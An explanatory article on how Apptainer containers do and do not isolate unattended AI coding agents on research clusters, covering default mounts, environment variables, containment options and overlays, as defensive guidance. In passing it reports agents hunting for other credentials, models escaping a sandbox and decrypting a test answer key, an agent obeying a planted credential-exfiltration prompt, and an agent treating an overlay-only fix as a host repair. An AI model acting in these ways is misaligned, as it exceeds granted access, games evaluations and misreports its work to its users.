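# Container isolation for unattended AI agents: what default-deny resource mapping guarantees

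## What is an agent container, and what is it meant to prevent?

An agent container is a closed-off environment in which an AI agent can access only the files, devices and network connections that someone has granted it. The agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output by editing files, running commands or fetching web pages. Developers used containers well before such agents existed, mostly to ship a program with everything it needs to run. Containers matter most for agent safety when the agent runs unattended, meaning without a person approving each action. Universities and research laboratories most often use Apptainer to run containers on their shared computers.

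### An agent left running overnight

Suppose a researcher has an account on a university cluster, a group of linked computers that thousands of people share. The researcher starts a coding agent in a project folder, asks it to fix a failing analysis program, and goes home. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a guide for users of an AI cluster at Harvard, recommends running long, unattended work as a batch job, which the cluster's scheduling software starts and ends automatically.

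The night then consists of a long series of tool calls. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for a named operation such as running a shell command or editing a file. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, explains that the model only writes the request and other software runs the operation. The result goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and writes its next request. The loop continues until the model stops asking for tools or reaches a limit. The software that starts the agent, passes it tasks and carries out its tool calls is the agent runtime. In the setup that USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes for the University of Southern California's clusters, the runtime runs on the cluster and the model runs in the provider's cloud. Every step therefore also sends the provider whatever the model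 needs to see, including file contents, command output and error messages.

This division of labour makes containment practical. Nobody on the cluster can restrict a model that runs on a distant server, but each command it requests runs locally as an ordinary program, which operating systems have long been able to restrict. A few tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers, so a container on the cluster cannot control them.

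The programs that the agent starts run under the researcher's account, with the same file permissions. They can read the home folder, including any access keys saved there, and can change or delete whatever the researcher could, including colleagues' data in group storage. Without a container, agent tools can generally read the entire file system of the host (the computer on which a container runs), according to NICHD's *Running agents in containers*, a guide from a group at the US National Institutes of Health. The agent still cannot open files that other users have closed to the researcher. It can also submit more jobs and, on Harvard's cluster, connect to the internet. USC CARC warns that one wrong command can delete the wrong directory or slow a login node for hundreds of people.

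Ordinarily a person can block an agent's actions, because agent runtimes offer a mode that asks for approval before editing files, running commands or reaching the network. But in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", and overnight nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's documentation of permission modes gives the alternatives for Claude Code. The runtime can refuse every call that would need approval, which is now the default for non-interactive runs but may leave an open-ended repair job stuck at its first obstacle. The user can also approve certain kinds of call in advance, have a second model review each action, or bypass the checks altogether. Anthropic advises bypassing them only inside isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and the Kempner Institute tells its users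 not to do it on the cluster at all, because compute nodes are online. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

The same article suggests that approval prompts offer little protection even when someone is at the keyboard. Users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual, and Anthropic published the result in support of its own automatic reviewer. That reviewer did far better, blocking 89% of the same commands, but it still let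 through about one in nine.

An unattended agent therefore needs a safeguard that does not depend on judging each action correctly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, runs Claude Code and OpenAI's similar tool Codex inside Apptainer. Its *Claude Code and Codex* distinguishes permissions, which determine whether the agent may perform an action, from the container, which limits what the action can reach. Anthropic's engineers make the same distinction in *How we contain Claude across products*, and they publish a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without approvals.

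### What a container consists of

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. A process can open a file, send data over the network or start another process only through a request to the kernel, called a system call. Every process runs under a user account, and the kernel checks that account against a file's permissions before it grants access.

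Account permissions on a cluster keep researchers out of one another's files, but they don't protect a researcher from their own agent, whose processes run under the same identity and pass the same checks. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as the root of the problem with coding agents, which run tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user". Restricting the agent therefore requires something other than the user's account permissions.

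Linux provides this isolation mainly through namespaces. Each namespace covers one kind of resource that is global to the machine, and the processes inside it appear to have "their own isolated instance" of that resource, according to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*. For example, a mount attaches a tree of files at some point in the folder structure, and a mount namespace gives a group of processes its own set of mounts. If that set leaves out the researcher's home folder, a process inside has no path to it, even if the file permissions would allow access. A bind mount makes a single host file or folder visible at a chosen path inside the container, either read-only or writable. Other namespaces similarly isolate the list of running processes and the network.

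A user namespace applies the idea to accounts. A process can hold administrator-like rights inside the namespace while having only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the machine. Setting up a container involves mounting file systems, which normally takes administrator rights, so a user namespace lets a person without those rights set one up. A cgroup, short for control group, is the kernel's limit on how much processor time and memory a group of processes may use. The example configuration in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* caps a container at two processors, two gigabytes of memory and a hundred processes.

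A container is a group of processes that run behind such namespaces, usually with their own file tree and sometimes with cgroup limits. The file tree comes from an image, a package of the operating-system files and software the processes need. The container program creates the namespaces, mounts the image, adds any host folders the user requested, and starts the first process. If it leaves out a namespace, the processes share that resource with the host, so two containers can differ greatly in how much they isolate.

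A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with its own kernel. A process in a container sends its system calls to the host's kernel, which the rest of the machine shares, so a flaw in that kernel could let the process out. In a virtual machine, system calls go to the guest's kernel, where a flaw does not directly expose the host, although the software that simulates the hardware can have flaws too. Anthropic rates the isolation of virtual machines as excellent if correctly set up and that of ordinary containers as "setup dependent", though virtual machines are slower and more complex. Anthropic uses a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who may not read shell commands, and containers with an additional layer between the process and the kernel for code that runs on its own servers.

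### Where Apptainer came from

Gregory Kurtzer wrote the original version of Apptainer, which was then called Singularity. *Apptainer Without Setuid* (Dykstra, 2022) explains its design by the needs of scientific computing. Clusters often ran old versions of Linux that lacked newer container features. Scientific software also tends to come as many very small files, which put a heavy load on a cluster's shared storage. Singularity packed them into one image file, and programs could then run faster inside the container than outside it. Dykstra counts this speed as a large factor in Singularity's adoption. Isolation was not the main reason people chose it. The image file's current format is SIF, the Singularity Image Format.

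Docker, the best-known container program, is poorly suited to such machines for two reasons, according to Apptainer's developers. First, a default Docker installation starts containers through a daemon, a permanent background program, which runs with administrator rights. Users who can ask the daemon to start a container can also ask it to do things their own accounts would not permit. On a machine with thousands of users, this effectively gives users administrator rights. Second, the daemon is hard to coordinate with the cluster's scheduler, which is meant to start and stop each user's work itself. OpenHands, a maker of agent software, therefore recommends Apptainer where users have no administrator access, where nobody can install the Docker daemon, or where security policy restricts Docker. The objection is to the daemon rather than to containers in general, and Podman, a close substitute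 for Docker, also runs without administrator rights.

Apptainer starts a container as a normal process under the user's account. Before ordinary users could create user namespaces, this required a helper program that briefly held administrator rights, called setuid mode. Since version 1.1.0, in 2022, Apptainer has defaulted to rootless mode, which uses user namespaces instead of a privileged helper. In both modes, the developers intend every restriction on the user outside the container to apply inside it too, and they block the usual ways a program gains further rights.

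Under Apptainer's design goal, an agent in a container can do no more than the researcher who runs it. This limit protects the cluster and its other users, whom Apptainer's developers had to consider when the person running a container also decided what ran in it. A researcher who leaves an agent alone overnight also needs to protect their own files and credentials from it. Namespaces and mounts can provide that protection, but the account model cannot, because the researcher's account is allowed to use those files and credentials.

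### Mistakes, planted instructions and unwanted aims

How strong the protection has to be depends on what might go wrong. The simplest source of harm is a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates misunderstandings, in which an agent takes a shared resource for its own, from overeager behaviour, in which it understands the goal but does more than the user would have approved. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent met a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access keys that might work. Neither case requires an attacker or a misaligned model. Anthropic tuned its automatic reviewer to these kinds of mistakes because it had real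 examples to work from.

The next source is prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in text the agent reads. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it may act on a sentence in the file as if the user had written it. NVIDIA considers this the primary threat to coding agents and lists malicious code repositories and the instruction files that agents read at startup among the carriers.

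Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against each of three recent Claude models with automatic review switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. But the testers had optimised those attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers who can keep adapting do better. Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. The defence also depends on the user's own instructions being trustworthy. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste in a harmless-looking prompt that included a request to send out the colleague's cloud credentials, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded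 that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the connection.

The remaining source is a model that pursues an unwanted aim that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. When Anthropic described its automatic reviewer, it wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. Its later account of containment includes examples that are harder to classify. Claude models had escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and had worked out which test they were taking and decrypted the answer key. The models were still more or less pursuing the assigned aim, but they treated the restrictions as obstacles.

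A folder that was never mounted in the container is safe from a mistaken command, an attacker, or a model trying to get around a restriction. A mistaken command fails because the path is missing, but an attacker or such a model may look for a gap in the boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding text of computer security, argues that safeguards against accidents are useful but have little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass them. USC CARC acknowledges this limit in its own safeguards. It gives agents cluster rules, fixed permissions and a live check on shell and file actions, but notes that a user can still install a separate copy of the agent, so a hard boundary across the cluster would also need controls on the network and on credentials.

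### Denying by default

A contained agent can cause harm through side effects, which are changes or disclosures outside the container that result from the agent's actions. Changes include a deleted file, a cancelled job, and a login node too busy to serve other users. People can often repair a change from a backup or an earlier version, but they cannot make someone forget a password or a patient record. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* put it this way: "disclosure has no undo". Read access therefore deserves at least as much caution as permission to delete, especially if the agent also has a network connection.

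To decide what the agent gets, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, advises: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Access starts at nothing, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which it allows any. This is now called default-deny, a rule that refuses everything it does not explicitly allow.

Their argument rests on the effects of mistakes, which are inevitable because some objects in a large system never get proper consideration. Suppose the researcher lists the forbidden files and forgets one that holds an access key. The agent can read the key, and nobody notices because everything runs normally. If the researcher instead lists the permitted folders and forgets the training data, the program fails with a missing-file error. That wastes a night of computing but exposes nothing, and the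 researcher can correct the list in the morning.

Lists of forbidden items also grow long. Anthropic's deployment guide lists more than a dozen kinds of file that commonly hold credentials, from cloud logins to package-registry tokens, and warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose some of them. The company also compiled a list of permission rules too broad to leave active during automatic review, and said that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete".

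A container's list of permitted things is a written resource declaration, which names the folders, variables, devices, connections and limits that the container is given. The namespaces exclude anything not on the list. A folder that is not listed has no path inside the container, so no rule has to recognise and reject an attempt to open it.

The usual complaint about sandboxing is that it takes too much work. Anthropic itself describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the host or the network weakens the isolation. The complaint is fair, and the work affects safety as well as convenience, because a researcher tired of missing-file errors can end them all by granting access to the whole home folder. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised this problem. Another of their principles is that an interface should be easy enough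 to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly. Under default-deny, the researcher still has to judge what the agent should access, but does so at the start of the run, before leaving the agent unattended.

### What a guarantee has to state

The claim that an agent is "safe inside a container" can be checked only if it specifies the effects it rules out, the trusted computing base, and the configuration it assumes. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

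For the overnight agent, a guarantee might be that no process in the container can change a file in the researcher's home folder. This holds if the processor, the kernel and the container program work as designed, and if the container was started without a writable mount of that folder and without a connection to any outside service that could change it for the agent.

The statement rules out only a narrow effect. The agent could still read the home folder, since preventing that would take a different mount list, and it could still ruin the project folder, which it has permission to edit. The statement also doesn't cover whether the repaired analysis program gives correct results. Saltzer and Schroeder reserve the word "confinement" for the stricter aim of letting a program use data without being able to release it. A list of permitted folders does not achieve that by itself.

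The trusted computing base tends to be larger than people expect. It includes the kernel, whose flaws can break the container's isolation, and every small program added to make the container usable. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, but that a network filter it built itself failed in its most consequential incident.

The assumed configuration is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a container still starts and runs normally with much of the host mounted inside it. This is a particular concern with Apptainer, whose developers state that they "favor integration over isolation", so the agent may be able to reach a good deal of the host unless the person who starts the container requests stricter isolation.

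## What can a program in an Apptainer container reach by default?

If the researcher packs the coding agent into an Apptainer image and starts it without any options, the agent sees the image's operating system, programs and libraries, but it can still reach much of what it could reach outside the container. Apptainer's *Quick Start* says that programs run in a container "as if they were running on your host system", with access to the host's files, sockets and ports. In one example, a command inside the container prints a file that the user saved in their home folder, although the user never asked Apptainer to make that folder available.

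Apptainer's defaults come close to default-allow for an agent. They aren't fully default-allow because Apptainer replaces the host's file tree with the image's, then adds back only certain host folders. Sigma2's *Filesystem Mounts in Apptainer*, a guide for users of Norway's national clusters, shows a command failing with "No such file or directory" on a file in project storage, then succeeding once the user binds that folder. But the folders Apptainer adds by default include some that a researcher would most want to keep from an agent.

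### What a plain run shares

Apptainer's *Bind Paths and Mounts*, in the version 1.5 guide, lists the whole home folder among the default bind mounts, so a program can reach any access keys and program settings the researcher keeps there. The current folder, where the researcher ran the command, is also mounted unless its path contains symbolic links (pointers from one path to another) that lead somewhere different inside the container. An agent that starts in a folder on project storage can therefore normally reach that folder but not the rest of the project storage.

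The other default mounts are system locations:

- `/tmp` and `/var/tmp`, where programs on the machine keep temporary files
- `/dev`, which has an entry for each hardware device
- `/proc` and `/sys`, through which the kernel gives out information about processes and hardware
- `/etc/hosts` and `/etc/localtime`, which hold network names and the time zone

Apptainer also supplies adapted copies of the files that list user accounts, groups and name servers, so programs inside recognise the user's name.

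The home and current folders are the host's originals, not copies. Sigma2 points out that changes a program makes there are written directly to the host's storage and persist after the container stops. If the agent deletes a results folder in the researcher's home, it is deleted from the host too. The image is read-only by default, but that protects only the image's own files.

The agent also inherits environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Many are harmless, such as the preferred language, but people also use them to pass access tokens to programs. According to *create.go* in the Debian package of Apptainer 1.4.5, nearly every variable passes into the container, and Apptainer does not check them for secrets. It sets its own values for `HOME` and `PATH`, drops the variable that would point programs to the host's libraries, and withholds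 its own settings.

Inside the container, the agent has the researcher's user identity and group rights. A user namespace set up without administrator rights can map only one group, so in rootless mode the researcher's other groups are not visible inside. According to Apptainer, the processes still keep the access that those groups give them, so someone who lists the groups inside the container would underestimate which files the agent can open.

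Finally, a plain container shares the host's process, IPC and network namespaces. *Isolation*, from the documentation of the German research centre DESY, shows the effect on processes. In a plain container, a command that lists running programs returns the host's processes. If the container is started with `--pid`, which creates a separate process namespace, the command returns only four: a small starter process, the shell, a test program and the listing command itself. A process can normally stop others that belong to the same user, so an agent in a plain container could mistakenly end the researcher's other work on that machine.

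Inter-process communication (IPC) covers certain ways for programs to exchange messages or share memory. Because the agent shares the host's network namespace, it uses the host's network connections and can send out what it reads.

### Why Apptainer shares so much

Apptainer's developers chose these defaults to give users easy access to graphics processors, network file systems and the fast links between a cluster's machines, following the principle of "integration over isolation". A user can download a public image and immediately run it on existing data, with their usual name and permissions. They don't have to copy large files into the container or ask an administrator for help.

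Separate namespaces can also interfere with scientific work. According to Apptainer, a separate process namespace can cause problems for the software that tracks jobs on a cluster and for some versions of MPI, the standard by which parts of a large computation exchange data. DESY warns that separate IPC namespaces can increase memory use, because similar programs can no longer share one copy of the same data. Some programs also need variables inherited from the host. DIAMOND-DIADEM's *Advanced isolation options for Apptainer* gives the example of a visualisation program that fails without the variable it uses to find the user's screen.

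These defaults suit a program that the user trusts, which an unattended agent is not. *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*, a comparison for people who run coding agents on clusters, calls a default container "barely more isolated than running directly on the host". The comparison is from a competing sandbox's documentation, and its judgement is a little harsh, since Sigma2's example shows that a program in the container can't see unmapped storage. But the judgement is about right for the home folder, environment variables, processes and network.

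### Taking away single folders

The most selective option is `--no-mount`, which cancels the default mounts the user names. It accepts short names for the system mounts, such as `home`, `cwd` (the current folder), `tmp`, `dev`, `proc` and `sys`. It also accepts the path of a folder the administrator has added, or `bind-paths` for all such folders.

Apptainer does not replace the missing mount, so the program finds whatever the image holds at that path. This can be nothing, as in DIAMOND-DIADEM's example, where `/dev` is empty. DIAMOND-DIADEM therefore advises using the option sparingly, above all for `/proc`, which many programs need. The option leaves everything the user did not name unchanged, including environment variables, other processes and the network.

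`--no-mount` is a list of exclusions and has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. If the user misspells a name, Apptainer warns that it is ignoring an unknown mount type and starts the container anyway, according to the code in Debian's *launcher_linux.go*, also from version 1.4.5. The folder the user meant to exclude stays visible, and if the job runs overnight, nobody is likely to read the warning until morning.

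`--no-home` does the same as `--no-mount home`. It removes the host's home folder from the container and makes visible any files the image keeps at that path. The current folder remains available, even if it is inside the home folder. This can be useful for an agent that starts in a project folder under the researcher's home, because the agent can reach the project but not the keys elsewhere in the home folder. But if the researcher runs the command from the home folder, the whole home folder stays mounted as the current folder, an exception included in Apptainer's option reference. Excluding both folders requires `--no-mount home,cwd`.

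### Replacing shared folders with empty ones

`--contain` replaces the home folder, `/tmp` and `/var/tmp` with empty folders in memory, so programs that expect to write there still can. It reduces `/dev` to the devices that discard data, supply zeros or supply random numbers, along with an area for shared memory and terminals. It also stops mounting the current folder, and the program starts in the empty home folder. DIAMOND-DIADEM shows a program that can no longer find an input file from the folder where the user typed the command.

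The substitute folders share a temporary space that Apptainer caps at 64 MiB by default, which an agent installing software could soon fill. Their contents are lost when the container stops, so an agent that saves its repaired analysis program in the in-memory home folder loses it at the end of the run. With `--workdir`, the user can place these folders in a chosen host folder instead, which avoids the small limit but lets the agent write to that folder on the host.

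If the image has its own files in the home folder, the empty substitute hides them. Adding `--no-home` removes the substitute and makes them visible.

`--contain` changes only the file system. The agent still inherits the environment variables, sees the host's processes through `/proc`, and shares the host's IPC and network. It also keeps the host's `/sys`, which the option does not replace. `--contain` therefore protects access keys stored in files but not those stored in environment variables.

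### Cleaning the environment

`--cleanenv` removes almost all environment variables inherited from the host but doesn't change which folders the program can reach. The code in Debian's package always lets through the terminal type and ten variables that describe network proxies, the servers through which some sites route their traffic. A proxy address can contain a username and password, so these variables may hold a credential. DIAMOND-DIADEM gives a different list of exceptions, naming only the home folder and the current folder.

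Variables that the user passes deliberately also reach the container. The user can name them with `--env`, read them from a file, or set them on the host with the prefix `APPTAINERENV_`, which Apptainer removes before passing them on. An old `APPTAINERENV_` line in a shell start-up file can therefore put a token into an otherwise clean container.

Apptainer (2026) released version 1.5.0 in May, adding a narrower option, `--no-env`, that blocks only the variables the user lists. It suits someone who wants to keep out one troublesome setting, but it is another list of exclusions, so a token the user forgets to list still enters the container.

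### What --containall covers

`--containall` is the broadest of these options, but published descriptions of it conflict. *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers* states that it "still does not filter environment variables" and recommends adding `--cleanenv` and `--pid`. But Apptainer's option reference, dated 23 July 2026, defines `--containall` as the option to "contain not only file systems, but also PID, IPC, and environment", where PID refers to process numbers. ManKier's *apptainer-run* manual page, dated 3 August 2026, has the same wording.

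In the code of Debian's package, `--containall` turns on everything that `--contain` does, creates new process and IPC namespaces, and cleans the environment as `--cleanenv` would. The extra options are therefore redundant but harmless. *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers* also lists the current folder as still visible under `--containall`, which is wrong because `--containall` includes `--contain`, which removes that folder.

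DESY overstates the isolation when it describes a container with `--containall` as "fully locked down". The code creates no new network namespace, so the agent keeps the host's network. It also creates no separate namespace for the hostname, though that is minor. The user identity, group rights and `/sys` also stay the same.

By default, Apptainer also does not use seccomp, a kernel feature that limits which system calls a process may make, or set limits on memory, processor time or the number of processes. The user has to request these restrictions. On a cluster the scheduler usually limits the whole job, but a container on a login node may have no limits of its own.

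With `--containall` alone, the agent has no project to work on and probably no key for reaching its model. The researcher has to add both, for instance by binding the project folder and passing one variable with `--env`. The researcher therefore lists what the agent can reach rather than what it can't, at least for files, variables and processes. A bind mount is still writable by default, so a researcher who wants the agent only to read a dataset has to mark the mount read-only.

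### Mappings that the command line does not show

A careful reader of the researcher's command could still get the list of permissions wrong, because Apptainer also takes instructions from elsewhere.

Some mounted folders come from the user's environment. `APPTAINER_BIND`, `APPTAINER_BINDPATH` and `APPTAINER_MOUNT` each hold a list of folders to mount, and Apptainer's guide suggests setting one of them in the shell's start-up file if the folders rarely change. The launcher code adds these folders to the ones on the command line, even if the user asked for containment. Cleaning the environment doesn't remove them either, because it affects only the variables that reach the program inside. A researcher who once added a shared data folder this way would therefore mount it as writable for every later agent, and the command wouldn't show it. Apptainer also sets `APPTAINER_BIND` inside each container,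 so a second container started within the first receives the same folders by default.

Most other options have a matching variable too. Apptainer's *Appendix*, in the guide to the older version 1.2, lists variables that choose a different home folder, turn on graphics processors or switch on `--containall`. These variables can therefore tighten a container as well as loosen it. The home folder variable needs particular care, because a comment in the launcher code implies that `--contain` withholds only the user's standard home folder, not one the user has chosen.

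Others come from the administrator, whose configuration file applies to everyone on the machine. A `bind path` entry adds a folder to every container, though Apptainer ignores such entries under `--contain`. The setting `mount hostfs` adds every file system mounted on the host. Apptainer documents no such exception for this setting, but the user can turn it off with `--no-mount hostfs`. Another setting adds NVIDIA graphics support to every run. Apptainer has two methods for this and uses the older one by default. According to a comment in the launcher code, the older method makes all the graphics devices appear in the container even under `--contain`.

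An administrator can also make the defaults stricter, for example by not mounting home folders or by supplying only the minimal `/dev`. But they can weaken containment by forbidding separate process or IPC namespaces, which part of `--containall` depends on. Plugins, which are small extensions to Apptainer, may change the finished configuration just before the container starts.

The same command can therefore map different resources on two clusters, or for two people on one cluster. To find out what an agent could reach, an investigator would need the command, the environment variables of the shell that ran it, the site's configuration file and any plugins.

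The table compares a plain run with `--containall`, assuming the standard configuration and no binds or variables added by the user.

| Resource | Plain run | With `--containall` |
|---|---|---|
| Home folder | The host's, writable | Empty folder in memory |
| Current folder | The host's, writable | Not mounted |
| `/tmp` and `/var/tmp` | The host's, writable | Empty folders in memory |
| Other storage on the host | Not mounted | Not mounted |
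| Devices | All of the host's `/dev` | Minimal set |
| Processes | All of the host's visible | Only the container's own visible |
| `/sys` | The host's | The host's |
| IPC | Shared with the host | Separate |
| Environment variables | Nearly all inherited | Terminal type and proxy settings inherited |
| User identity and group rights | The researcher's | The researcher's |
| Network | The host's | The host's |
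| System-call filter | None | None |
| Memory, processor and process limits | None from Apptainer | None from Apptainer |

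## What do a read-only image and a separate write layer guarantee?

An unattended agent often needs to change the container's own programs and system files, for instance to install a package, but the image that holds them is read-only. The researcher can allow these changes by adding an overlay, a write layer that stores them and leaves the image as it was. Discarding the overlay undoes everything the agent did to the container's own system, but not its changes to folders mounted from the host. If the researcher keeps the overlay, one run's changes carry over into the next.

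### An image that no program inside can edit

Apptainer's *Signing and Verifying Containers* lists five objects in an example SIF file: the definition file (the recipe for building the image), two blocks of metadata, the container's file system and a signature. The file system is in SquashFS format, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Squashfs 4.0 Filesystem* describes as compressed and read-only. A separate program writes the whole file system when someone builds the image, and nothing can edit it in place afterwards.

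The image stays read-only even when the user has administrator-like rights inside the container. Apptainer's `--fakeroot` option makes the user appear as the administrator there, but it "cannot make read-only filesystems writable", according to *OverlayFS and Fakeroot* in the documentation for CondaTainer, a tool for managing software on clusters.

On the host, however, the SIF is an ordinary file. If the researcher stores it in the project folder and binds that folder as writable, the agent can delete or replace the image, and the next run would start from any replacement. The image therefore belongs in a folder the agent can't write to.

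### How an overlay records changes

An overlay combines two folder trees into one. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, the documentation for the Linux kernel's overlay driver, calls them the lower and upper trees. In Apptainer, the image is the lower tree, and the write layer holds the upper tree and a scratch folder for the driver. Programs in the container see only the merged result.

When a program reads a file that exists only in the image, it gets the image's copy, and the read adds nothing to the write layer. If the image and the write layer both have a file at the same path, the program gets the one in the write layer. If both have a folder at the same path, the driver merges the two lists of names.

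The first time a program opens an image file for writing, the driver copies it up to the write layer. It creates any missing parent folders there, then a new file with the same owner and permissions, and normally copies all the data, even if the program then changes only one character or nothing at all. From then on, the program works on the copy.

When a program deletes a file that is in the image, the driver cannot remove it, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the write layer. The marker hides the image's file of that name and is invisible to programs. If a program deletes a whole folder and creates a new one with the same name, the driver marks the new folder as opaque, which hides the contents of the image's folder.

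Deleting a secret therefore doesn't remove it from the image. If the agent deletes an access key stored in the image, the key disappears from the agent's view but remains in the SIF, and anyone who starts the image without that overlay can read it.

Apptainer tries the kernel's driver first and falls back to fuse-overlayfs, a separate program that does the same job. If the driver works correctly, nothing an agent writes, renames or deletes through the merged tree changes the image.

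### Where the changes go

Apptainer offers four kinds of write layer, which differ in how much they hold and how long they last.

`--writable-tmpfs` keeps the changes in memory and discards them when the container stops. It shares the space that `--contain` uses for its temporary folders, so the same 64 MiB default applies unless the administrator raises it. In *How to use apptainer to run in a writeable mode?*, a thread on Apptainer's discussion list, Mansell (2024) describes a weather model that had to write about 20 GB per run. The option failed with an out-of-space error, although the machine had 378 GB of memory. Apptainer takes up memory only as files need it, but raising the limit can cause a different failure, because files in memory count towards a job's memory allowance. The University of Alberta's guide for cluster users warns that jobs can get killed this way.

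The second kind is an image file that contains a complete file system in ext3, a standard Linux format. The user creates it with `apptainer overlay create` and attaches it with `--overlay`, and it keeps its contents between runs. ManKier's *apptainer-overlay-create* (2025) also gives a default size of 64 MiB for this kind, but the user can choose a larger one. A fixed file occupies its full size on disk from the start, while a sparse file takes up space only as data is written. In an example from Apptainer's *Persistent Overlays*, a sparse file with a nominal size of 1 GiB occupies 33 MB. A copying tool that doesn't support sparse files will produce a full-size copy.

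An ordinary host folder can also serve as the overlay. It is simpler to set up, but it generally works badly on network file servers, where clusters tend to keep their data. Mansell got one working on a machine's local disk. If Apptainer runs in setuid mode, only the administrator can use a folder as the overlay, unless user namespaces are also available. An ext3 file has an advantage for an unattended agent because its size limits how much a runaway program can write to the overlay. In a host folder, the program could use up the researcher's storage quota.

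The user can also embed an ext3 overlay in the SIF, so that the image and the changes stay in one file. Apptainer can't embed a writable overlay in a signed or encrypted image, so a researcher who already has a signed image needs a separate overlay to keep changes.

Many containers can share one image, but each needs its own write layer. According to Brown, if two overlays use the same upper tree at once, the results are undefined. Mansell had several hundred containers that could not share one overlay file because of locking, and creating a large file for each would have taken too long.

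### What `--writable` changes

Descriptions of `--writable` disagree about what it modifies. Arch Linux's *apptainer(1)* manual page says only that the option "makes the file system accessible as read/write". An example in Apptainer's command reference uses it to run a package update on a SIF, which suggests that the image itself changes. *Container Isolation in sac*, part of the documentation for scitex-agent-container, a program that runs Claude agents in Apptainer, says that the option "modifies the SIF itself". Apptainer's guide to overlays says that the option modifies the overlay embedded in the SIF.

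The effect depends on what the user starts:

- **A SIF with no embedded overlay.** The container does not start. Layton (2020), in *Error using --writable option*, got the message "no SIF writable overlay partition found" from Singularity, as Apptainer was then called. Nordsiek (2023), in *HPC System Administration*, a course exercise from the University of Göttingen, has students reproduce the failure and explains that SquashFS images are always read-only.
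- **A SIF with an embedded overlay.** Changes go into the overlay. The SquashFS part stays the same, but the SIF file as a whole does not, because the overlay is inside it.
- **A sandbox, meaning an image unpacked into an ordinary folder.** Changes alter the image itself, and no clean copy remains unless the user made one.

scitex-agent-container is therefore right that the file changes, but wrong if a reader takes this to mean the original system files. For the sandbox, Dykstra told Mansell that `--writable` should work but is "generally not recommended". He preferred to leave the image read-only and bind a writable folder where the program needs to write. Mansell's weather model couldn't easily follow this advice, because it writes into the same folder as its own program files.

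According to Apptainer's guide, an embedded overlay is read-only without `--writable`. But one example on the same page writes to an embedded overlay without that option, so the rule is worth testing on your own installation before you rely on it.

### One night's changes

Suppose the overnight agent needs a Fortran compiler to repair the analysis program. The researcher has started the container with a write layer and with `--fakeroot`, because most images let only the administrator change system files. The agent installs the compiler, adds a line to `/etc/bash.bashrc` (a settings file for the command shell), and deletes `/usr/local/bin/convert-old`, an outdated script that came with the image.

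| Action | The image holds | The write layer holds | The agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the compiler | No compiler | The compiler's files | The compiler |
| Edits `/etc/bash.bashrc` | The original file | A complete edited copy | The edited copy |
| Deletes the script | The script | A whiteout | No script |

The package manager also saves a new version of its list of installed packages in the write layer. The kind of write layer determines what remains the following night.

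| Write layer | First run | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three changes fail | The original image |
| In memory | The changes succeed if they fit | The original image |
| ext3 file or host folder | The changes succeed | All three changes if the researcher attaches the same overlay, otherwise the original image |
| Embedded in the SIF | The changes succeed with `--writable` | All three changes |

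An embedded overlay is the easiest kind of overlay to forget because it comes with the image. In Apptainer's example, a text editor installed in one run is available in the next, even though the second command includes no overlay option.

With the in-memory layer, the installation may fail. A compiler and its dependencies can exceed 64 MiB, and under `--contain` anything the agent downloads to `/tmp` uses the same space. Once the space runs out, writes fail, and the agent may be left with a half-installed compiler for the rest of the night. Even the one-line edit can fail, since the driver needs room to copy the whole file. The image is unchanged, and the partly installed files disappear when the container stops. But the agent will probably look for somewhere else to write, and if only the writable project folder has enough room, it may install the compiler there, on the host.

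### What a reset leaves in place

If the researcher starts the same image with an empty write layer, the container's own files are exactly as they were the night before. Nobody has to work out what the agent changed or trust the agent's account of it.

Discarding the overlay does not undo writes to bind mounts, which can hold the agent's instructions and memory. scitex-agent-container's *How sac works* describes a home folder that is bind-mounted from the host and holds the agent's instruction file, settings, automatic commands and a record of its state. All of these would remain after the overlay is replaced.

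Keeping changes in the overlay can also mislead an agent about what it has changed. In a trial that scitex-agent-container describes, a link in a mounted project folder pointed to a copy of Python under `/opt`. Inside the container, the link led to the container's own `/opt`, which had no such file. The agent made a fix there and proceeded as though it had repaired the host, but the fix existed only in the overlay and left the host untouched.

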